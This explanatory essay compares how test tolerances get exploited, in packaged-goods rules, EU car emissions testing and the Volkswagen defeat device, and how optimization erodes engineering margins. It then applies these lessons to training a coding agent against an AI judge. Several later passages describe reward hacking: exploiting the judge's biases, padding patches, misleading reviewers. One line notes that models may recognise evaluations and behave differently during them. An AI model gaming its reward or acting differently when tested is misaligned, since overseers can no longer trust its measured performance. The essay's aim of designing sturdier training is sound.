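In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017), which introduced the WLTP, that NEDC figures no longer reflected real emissions. The new cycle averages 46.5 km/h instead of 33.3 km/h, and cars stand still for 13.0% of it. The test vehicle is also heavier, and the rules for its tyres are stricter.

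A year later, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1832* (2018) changed how the test treats its tolerances. It accepts that nobody could run the test without some tolerance, but requires laboratories to correct the result for certain deviations from the target conditions. If the battery loses charge during the test, for example, the laboratory can measure the current and add the CO₂ that the engine would have emitted to replace the charge. A driver or a car can still deviate from the target, but TUG and TNO (2014), in a draft on such corrections, expected the corrections to remove much of the manufacturer's reason for placing a test at the favourable edge of its range.

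The correction works only for deviations that the laboratory records and can convert into CO₂. Ligterink and colleagues calculate that a very skilled driver or a robot could use the permitted variation in speed to avoid 13% of the energy lost in braking during the WLTP, compared with 3% in the NEDC. They found no evidence of how far manufacturers did this. ICCT (2016) predicted that the WLTP would roughly halve the gap but that new loopholes could widen it again.

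The EU now also collects data from the cars themselves. Since 2021, new petrol, diesel and plug-in hybrid cars have had to record their fuel use on board. In its first report on these data, in 2024, the Commission put the real emissions of petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 about 20% above their official WLTP values. That is close to the halving of the gap that ICCT had predicted. For plug-in hybrids, real emissions were about three and a half times the official value, mainly because the official calculation assumes drivers charge these cars and use electric power much more often than they do. Regulators can use the fuel records to correct that assumption, which a stricter laboratory test would leave in place.

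### Defeat devices

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

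Software that makes a car behave differently during an official test is known as a defeat device. It does not exploit a tolerance, because the laboratory correctly measures how the car behaves during the test and would get the same result with no tolerance at all. Charging the battery before a test lowers measured emissions by a few grams per kilometre at most, but nothing in the test limits how much a car's emissions can differ between the test and normal driving. Language models that recognise an evaluation raise the same problem, because they may behave differently during it.

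The EU therefore chose different remedies, adding emissions tests on public roads and requiring manufacturers to declare any conditions under which a car changes its emission controls. The 2018 regulation introduced a common method for assessing these declarations and a public list of the strategies that authorities had rejected. It also requires authorities to test cars already on the road, covering a share of the approved types every year. Manufacturers had been doing these checks themselves and had reported very few failures to the authorities, even while recalling cars over emissions.

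### What separates the cases

| | Packaged goods | Energy labels before the reform | NEDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tolerance? | Legislators, after surveys of filling machines | Legislators, on technical advice | Legislators, in the test procedure |
| Who measures? | Packer, with official sampling | Manufacturer, with official spot checks | Manufacturer prepares the car and supplies the road load |
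| Is the average also constrained? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the tested quantity the wanted one? | Yes, the contents of the pack | Largely, but under laboratory conditions | Only in part |
| Gain from using the tolerance | About 1 g in 500 g without much risk | Up to the full tolerance, often 10% | 13 to 20 g/km in TNO's tests |

For packaged goods, the gain in the table is what a packer could achieve, calculated from the rules, while the NEDC figure comes from measurements. The calculation shows that a packer has little reason to underfill packs, but it doesn't prove that packs are full.

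The average rule is the clearest difference. The limit for single packs allows for the imprecision of filling machines, whose unintended errors fall on both sides of the target. If every error is in the packer's favour, the average reveals it. NEDC test conditions could also vary in both directions, as TNO's early results show, but no rule required a manufacturer's tests to balance out. The EU did limit each manufacturer's average CO₂ emissions, but it calculated that average from the optimized test values, so the limit increased the pressure on manufacturers to use the latitude in the test conditions.

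An average rule would not have been enough for cars, because it protects buyers only if the test measures what they care about. A pack that holds 500 g of flour when inspected still holds 500 g in the buyer's kitchen. But a car's fuel consumption depends on speed, weather and equipment, so a manufacturer could improve the official figure with technology that did little on the road. Removing all tolerances from the test would not have closed that part of the gap between official and on-road consumption.

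Who does the measuring also matters, though how much is unclear. Packers weigh their own goods, just as car manufacturers did much of their own testing. But an inspector can repeat a packer's measurement in minutes with an ordinary scale, while even TNO could not reproduce the manufacturers' optimized car tests. With only three cases that differ in several ways, we can't separate the effect of easy checking from that of the average rule.

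### From manufacturers to training

If results at the favourable edge of a permitted range earn more reward, training moves the agent towards that edge, even though the training program has no intention of exploiting the tolerance. Suppose the coding company's reference patches average 80 lines, the judge scores longer patches slightly higher, and the only rule is the limit of 300 lines. Training could raise the average to 250 lines without any patch breaking the rule.

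The company could add an average rule requiring the mean length to stay near 80 lines, or it could follow the WLTP and correct the reward for length, so that a longer patch earns no extra reward. Either measure would work for length, which a program can count exactly. But the agent could still exploit a preference of the judge that the company has not noticed, just as correcting for battery charge did not deal with stop-start systems.

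An average rule for quality has to use the maintainers' verdicts. Training already raises the judge's acceptance rate, so it would easily meet a company requirement that the judge accept at least 70% of patches on average. The rule for packs works because filling a pack differently does not change how the inspector's scale measures it. The company's nearest equivalent to the scale is the panel, but reading patches takes far longer than weighing packs, and an agent could learn to write patches that mislead the panel.

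Averages also work less well for code than for flour, where a heavy pack makes up for a light one. If one patch opens a security hole, 99 good patches don't make up for it. For such faults the company needs an absolute limit for each item, like the Directive's third rule. If a program can detect the fault, the company can enforce that limit with an automatic check on every patch.

The company can apply the rule in Regulation 2016/2282 to training only by building it into how the reward is calculated. A manufacturer can read that the tolerance is for inspectors and faces penalties for using it, but a training program responds only to the reward. Suppose the judge gave numerical scores with a pass mark of 0.80, and the company rewarded every patch above 0.75 to allow for the judge's random errors. Before training, a patch at 0.76 might well be a good one that the judge had scored slightly too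 low. During training, the reward would give the agent no incentive to score higher than 0.75, so 0.75 would become the real pass mark, much as the lamp industry's tolerance became part of its thresholds. Keeping the allowance secret would not help, because the agent would still receive a reward at 0.76 and none at 0.74. The company can avoid this by keeping the allowance out of the reward and using it only in a final evaluation, on verdicts not used in training.

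The rules also limited how much car manufacturers could gain from the tolerances, because they listed the permitted ranges for speed, temperature and other conditions, while there is no such list for the judge's errors. Training is also much faster than car design. The gap in fuel consumption grew over several generations of cars, and the first WLTP tests came about ten years after it began to grow rapidly. A training run can go through a comparable change in days, so an annual inspection like those for cars would come too late.

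## How engineers keep an optimized design within its margins

Some manufacturers knowingly exploited the tolerances in official tests. A design can also lose its safety margin without anyone trying to exploit that margin, because the cheapest or lightest design that meets a requirement usually has little to spare. Engineers have found this problem in assembled parts, thin-walled structures and wings.

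### Five parts in a slot

Five spacers, each 10.00 mm thick with a tolerance of ±0.10 mm, have to fit side by side in a slot. In a worst-case calculation, the designer adds the tolerances. The stack could be 0.50 mm too thick, so the slot must be 50.50 mm wide.

Five spacers will rarely all be at their upper limit by chance, so many designers combine the tolerances by root-sum-of-squares, as they would the rows of an uncertainty budget. That gives a combined tolerance of √5 × 0.10 = 0.22 mm and a slot of 50.22 mm. If the thicknesses are independent and normally distributed around 10.00 mm, and the tolerance equals three standard deviations, only about 1 stack in 600 will be too thick for the slot.

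Now suppose a machinist grinds the spacers down from thicker blanks. Grinding takes time, and a spacer ground too thin is scrap, so the machinist stops grinding each one soon after it comes within tolerance. The spacers average 10.05 mm with a standard deviation of 0.017 mm. Almost all of them pass inspection, but the average stack is 50.25 mm thick and 79% of stacks don't fit. The machinist has followed the drawing and saved money. The designer's calculation failed because it assumed that thick and thin spacers would balance out.

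The designer can either use the worst-case slot or add a limit on the batch average, as the law on packaged goods does. If each batch had to average within 0.01 mm of 10.00 mm, a slot of 50.27 mm would be enough.

Training can likewise push errors in the same direction. Suppose the coding company's judge gives numerical scores and is slightly biased by each of five features of a patch, such as long comments. In the reference policy's patches, each feature raises or lowers the score by 0.02 at random, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of only 0.045. An agent that learns to write patches in which all five features raise the score gains 0.10 on every patch.

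### Loss inside the tolerance

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi objected to treating every part within tolerance as equally good. A customer can hardly tell a part just inside the limit from one just outside it, so the loss can't begin at the limit. Let *L*(*y*) be the loss from a product whose measured property is *y*, and let *m* be the target. If the loss is zero at the target and grows in both directions, its slope there is zero, and the first term left in a Taylor series is the quadratic one:

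*L*(*y*) = *k*(*y* − *m*)²

The average loss over many products with mean μ and standard deviation σ is then *k*[σ² + (μ − *m*)²]. By this measure, the machinist's spacers cause 2.5 times the loss of spacers centred on 10.00 mm, although they vary only half as much.

Textbooks often illustrate the argument with Sony televisions from two factories, one in Japan and one in San Diego. Both aimed for the same colour density, with a tolerance of ±5 units. The Japanese sets clustered around the target in a bell curve, and about 0.3% fell outside the limits. The San Diego sets were spread evenly across the tolerance, with almost none outside. The standard deviation was 1.67 units for the Japanese sets and 2.89 for the San Diego sets, so the San Diego factory had three times the average loss despite producing fewer defective sets.

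The evidence for this story is thin, and the comparison is best read as a worked example. Textbooks trace it to an April 1979 article in the Japanese newspaper *Asahi*, not to published data. The two standard deviations exactly match those calculated for an ideal bell curve six standard deviations wide and a perfectly flat distribution, so they probably come from assumed shapes, not measurements. The threefold loss also comes from Taguchi's formula, not from records of complaints or repairs.

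Taguchi's argument doesn't require the loss to be quadratic. For example, the time that the coding agent saves maintainers rises linearly with its merge rate, so it doesn't change abruptly at the limit of 0.60.

### Small dents and large losses of strength

For thin-walled structures, a small deviation can matter far more than Taguchi's formula suggests. A thin metal cylinder under a growing load along its axis keeps its shape until it suddenly crumples, or buckles. Early in the twentieth century, engineers could calculate the load at which a perfect cylinder would buckle. *Advances in Shell Buckling* (2014) reports that real cylinders collapsed at about a quarter of that load, even in careful laboratory tests.

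The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter explained most of the difference in his 1945 thesis. Slight ripples in the wall, too small to see, greatly reduce the load it can carry. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), a design guide also known as SP-8007, gives his result for a small ripple that runs evenly around the cylinder. If ε is the height of the ripple divided by the wall thickness, the fraction of the perfect cylinder's load that remains is

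γ = 1 + *x* − √(*x*(2 + *x*)),  with *x* = 1.24ε for typical metals

For a wall 1 mm thick, a ripple 0.01 mm high reduces the strength by 15%, and one 0.1 mm high reduces it by 39%. The first hundredth of a millimetre causes the largest loss because, for small ripples, the loss grows with the square root of their height.

A cylinder is so sensitive partly because its shape lets it buckle into many different patterns at nearly the same load. Optimization can create this problem in structures that would not otherwise have it. A program that strengthens a structure raises its lowest buckling load until it meets the next lowest, then has to raise both together until they meet a third. The more dimensions the program can adjust, the more ways of failing it brings to the same load. J. M. T. Thompson warned of this in a 1972 paper, *Optimization as a generator of structural instability*.

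### When two ways of failing coincide

The standard example is a column that van der Neut (1969) analysed in *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members*. Two flat plates, the flanges, carry the load, and thin webs hold them apart. The whole column can bow sideways, or a flange can wrinkle. Neither is especially dangerous alone, since a wrinkled flange can still carry more load.

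Together they can cause a sudden collapse. No column is perfectly straight, and a slight bow puts extra compression on the flange on the inside of the curve. That flange wrinkles early and loses stiffness, so the column bows further and compresses the flange even more. If one flange wrinkles and keeps 40% of its stiffness, the column keeps 57% of its original resistance to bowing.

A simplified calculation shows the effect on an optimized design. It compares columns of the same length and weight but different widths, each with flanges as far apart as they are wide. The load at which a column bows rises with the square of its width. But a wider column has thinner flanges, and the load at which they wrinkle falls with the fourth power of the width. A perfect column is strongest when these two loads are equal, and their value at that point is set to 100. Each column is then given an initial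 bow of 1% of the distance between its flanges, and is assumed to collapse when its inner flange wrinkles.

| Design | Bowing load | Wrinkling load | Load carried with the bow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for a perfect column | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13% |
| 2.5% narrower | 95 | 111 | 88 | 8% |
| 10% narrower | 81 | 152 | 79 | 2% |

The optimized column loses six times as large a share of its strength as the narrowest one, but it remains the stronger of the two because it started out stronger. The best column is slightly narrower than the theoretical optimum, but only about 1% stronger.

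Greater sensitivity therefore doesn't always make the optimized design a bad choice. *Mode Interaction in Structures* (Byskov, 2004), a review of the field, notes that the "naive" design with coinciding loads may still be the best, and that early studies of lattice columns exaggerated the effect because they ignored the continuity of the flanges. *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling* (Shen and Wadee, 2017) reports similar doubts about the size of the effect in stiffened plates, but describes several later studies that confirm severe losses when the two loads are close. The danger is greatest for a designer who relies on the calculated 100 and leaves no margin.

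Adding a minimum buckling load to the optimization doesn't remove the sensitivity. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, also restrict how the load changes just after buckling begins. In the simplest unstable case, their version of Koiter's theory implies that the structure can carry about

1 − 2√(*s*Δ)

of its ideal load, where Δ is the size of the imperfection and *s* is how steeply the load falls after buckling. For a simple frame of two beams with *s* = 0.38, an imperfection of 0.001 costs 4% of the strength and one of 0.01 costs 12%. By keeping *s* small, the program produces a structure that loses less when it isn't perfect.

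### NASA's knockdown factors

Long before engineers could calculate the effect of real dents, they needed to design rockets. They multiplied the theoretical buckling load by a "knockdown factor" based on tests. NASA's factor for a plain cylinder under compression depends on its radius *r* and wall thickness *t*:

γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)),  with φ = √(*r*/*t*)/16

For a cylinder with a radius of 1 m, the formula lets an engineer count on 58% of the calculated strength if the wall is 10 mm thick, but only 22% if it is 1 mm thick. The formula follows the lower edge of the results of about 200 compression tests from 1928 to 1960, in which some cylinders failed at only 10% of the theoretical load.

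Koiter's formula can convert each factor back into a ripple height, as one of NASA's design methods does. In the example, both factors give a ripple slightly over 1 mm high. The formula is meant for small ripples, so it is less reliable for the thinner wall, but the result suggests why a single curve worked for so many cylinders. A workshop's errors may depend more on the size of the cylinder than on the thickness of its wall.

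The factors also reflect how people built and tested cylinders decades ago. NASA now considers them overly conservative for many modern structures, since cylinders in precise tests often reach 70% to 90% of the theoretical load. Designers can use a less cautious value if they measure the cylinder's actual shape, include it in a detailed computer model, and check the model against tests, aiming for agreement within 10%. According to the guide, designers should also be careful using the compression formula for cylinders more than five times as long as their radius, because the tests didn't cover them.

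### Airfoils with a bump for every test point

A program can also fit a design too closely to the conditions engineers use to calculate its performance. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used a program to reshape the airfoil, or wing section, of the human-powered aircraft *Daedalus*. The program reduced drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, a typical value for the aircraft in flight. Drela reports a 13% reduction, but the two drag values printed beside that figure imply 16%.

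Drela then calculated the drag at other lift coefficients. The more freedom the program had to adjust the shape, the narrower the range in which the new airfoil was better than the original. With the most freedom, the range shrank to almost nothing, and the new airfoil was worse for practical purposes.

The cause was a small bump on the surface. Air flowing over this kind of wing separates from the surface for a short distance, leaving a bubble of slow air that adds drag. The bump filled the bubble, but when the lift changed, the bubble moved and the bump made the flow worse. The program had correctly solved the problem Drela gave it, which was to reduce drag at one operating point.

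Drela next asked for low drag at two points, and the program produced an airfoil with two bumps. With six points, from 0.8 to 1.6, it produced six bumps. Adding points reduced the drag penalty between them, and the six-point airfoil seemed slightly better than the original over part of the range. But drag still rose between the points, and the shape would have been difficult to build.

A second example used an airfoil for flight near the speed of sound. Optimizing it at 0.74 times the speed of sound cut its drag at that speed by 37% but increased it considerably at lower speeds. Drela considered the version optimized at four speeds an attractive improvement over the original, even though small bumps remained.

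Adding points therefore helped with the drag between them, but Drela still had to work out which points to choose, how much weight to give each one, and which practical requirements were missing from the problem. Drela suggested that the number of points must grow in proportion to the number of adjustable features, because a program with finer control of the shape can fit bumps into smaller gaps between points. Limiting the number of features also works, but it may exclude a better design.

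### Putting the scatter into the objective

Instead of optimizing a perfect structure and then subtracting a margin, engineers can include the expected imperfections from the start. In robust optimization, the program looks for a design that performs well on average and varies little. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, maximize

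*a* × (mean load/*A*) − (1 − *a*) × (standard deviation/*B*)

where the load is the buckling load, *A* and *B* put the two terms on a common scale, and *a* sets their relative importance. The program adds random dents to each candidate design, calculates the buckling load for each set of dents, and finds the mean and standard deviation.

Including the scatter in the optimization of a star-shaped dome of struts cut the standard deviation of the buckling load by 51% and the mean by 35%. Judged by the load three standard deviations below the mean, the new dome is safer only if the original dome's standard deviation was more than about 23% of its mean. Otherwise, the new dome's buckling load is more consistent but lower in nearly every case.

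Reliability-based optimization avoids this difficulty by using the probability of failure itself. For a design *d* with strength *R* and load *S*, both uncertain, the program minimizes

cost(*d*) + (cost of a failure) × *P*(*R* < *S*)

or minimizes cost(*d*) alone while keeping *P*(*R* < *S*) below a chosen limit. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, then

*P*(*R* < *S*) = Φ(−β),  with β = (μ_R − μ_S)/√(σ_R² + σ_S²)

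Suppose a strut carries an average load of 50 kN with a standard deviation of 5 kN, and the standard deviation of strength between struts is 10% of the average. A strut with an average strength of 50 kN would fail half the time. To keep the probability of failure below 1 in 10,000, the reliability index β must be at least 3.72, which requires an average strength of 87.5 kN. If a better factory reduced the variation in strength to 5%, 73 kN would be enough. If strength is proportional to weight, the strut could then be 17% lighter, and the designer can compare that saving with the cost of the better factory.

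The 1 in 10,000 figure depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Suppose the difference between strength and load has the same mean and standard deviation but follows a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails. The probability of failure is then 26 in 10,000. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the probability could be as high as 6.7%. Testing a few hundred struts would not show whether the rate is 1 or 26 in 10,000, because few or none would fail in either case.

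The program must also be able to calculate the strength of designs that nobody has built. *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) applies the method to shells and replaces many computationally intensive buckling calculations with a statistical approximation. The approximation can only be as good as the physical model behind it and the imperfections fed into that model. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures* finds that random imperfections significantly change the best design for a column, but it has to assume how they vary along the column's length. Liu, Xiao and Cirak build their random dents from the dome's own buckling patterns, while NASA notes that dents in real cylinders typically have other shapes.

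### What carries over to AI objectives

Testing the optimized item is the easiest of these practices to apply to AI. Drela found the fault by calculating the drag between the chosen points, where the program was not set to reduce it. If the coding company trains its agent on bug reports from ten software projects, the maintainers should also read patches for projects outside those ten. The agent could do well on new tasks from the same ten projects even if it had learned habits suited only to them.

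Drela's rule about the number of points is harder to apply to language models. They have billions of adjustable parameters and can fix bugs they have never seen, even though developers do not train them on billions of separate bug reports. The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how closely training will fit a model to its tasks, so the company has to measure the difference in the model's performance between familiar and unfamiliar projects.

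The company can also use the reward to penalize patches whose scores vary. It could score each patch with several judges and several wordings of the prompt, then subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, as some developers already do with ensembles of reward models. This discourages patches that pass under only one wording. As with the dome, the method accounts only for the kinds of variation the designer included.

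Keeping spare margin against each kind of failure is useful even without a theory of how the failures interact. Suppose the agent must meet separate limits for merge rate, security and running time, and its measured values lie exactly on all three. If the errors are symmetric and independent, and there is no earlier information, the chance that it actually meets all three limits is 1 in 8. A guard band that reduces the risk of missing each limit to 5% raises that chance to 86%. The failures may also reinforce each other, as they do in van der Neut's column. Longer patches take more time to review, and tired maintainers may then miss more security flaws.

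For a column, an engineer can calculate that interaction from the laws of mechanics. Koiter's theory also relates the height of a ripple in a cylinder to the cylinder's loss of strength, and a scanner can measure the ripple before anyone loads the cylinder. No comparable equation uses the size of a judge's errors on the reference policy to predict how far the merge rate will fall. The bounds based on chi-squared divergence give only the worst case.

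A knockdown factor based on experience doesn't need such an equation, but it requires a collection of similar items tested to failure. The coding company has only two rounds of training to draw on. In the first, it predicted a gain of eight points in the merge rate and measured seven, which would suggest a factor of 0.88. In the second, it predicted a gain of five points and measured a loss of five. A cylinder with a factor of 0.22 still carries some load, but no positive factor could have made the second prediction safe, because the reduced figure would still have been a gain.
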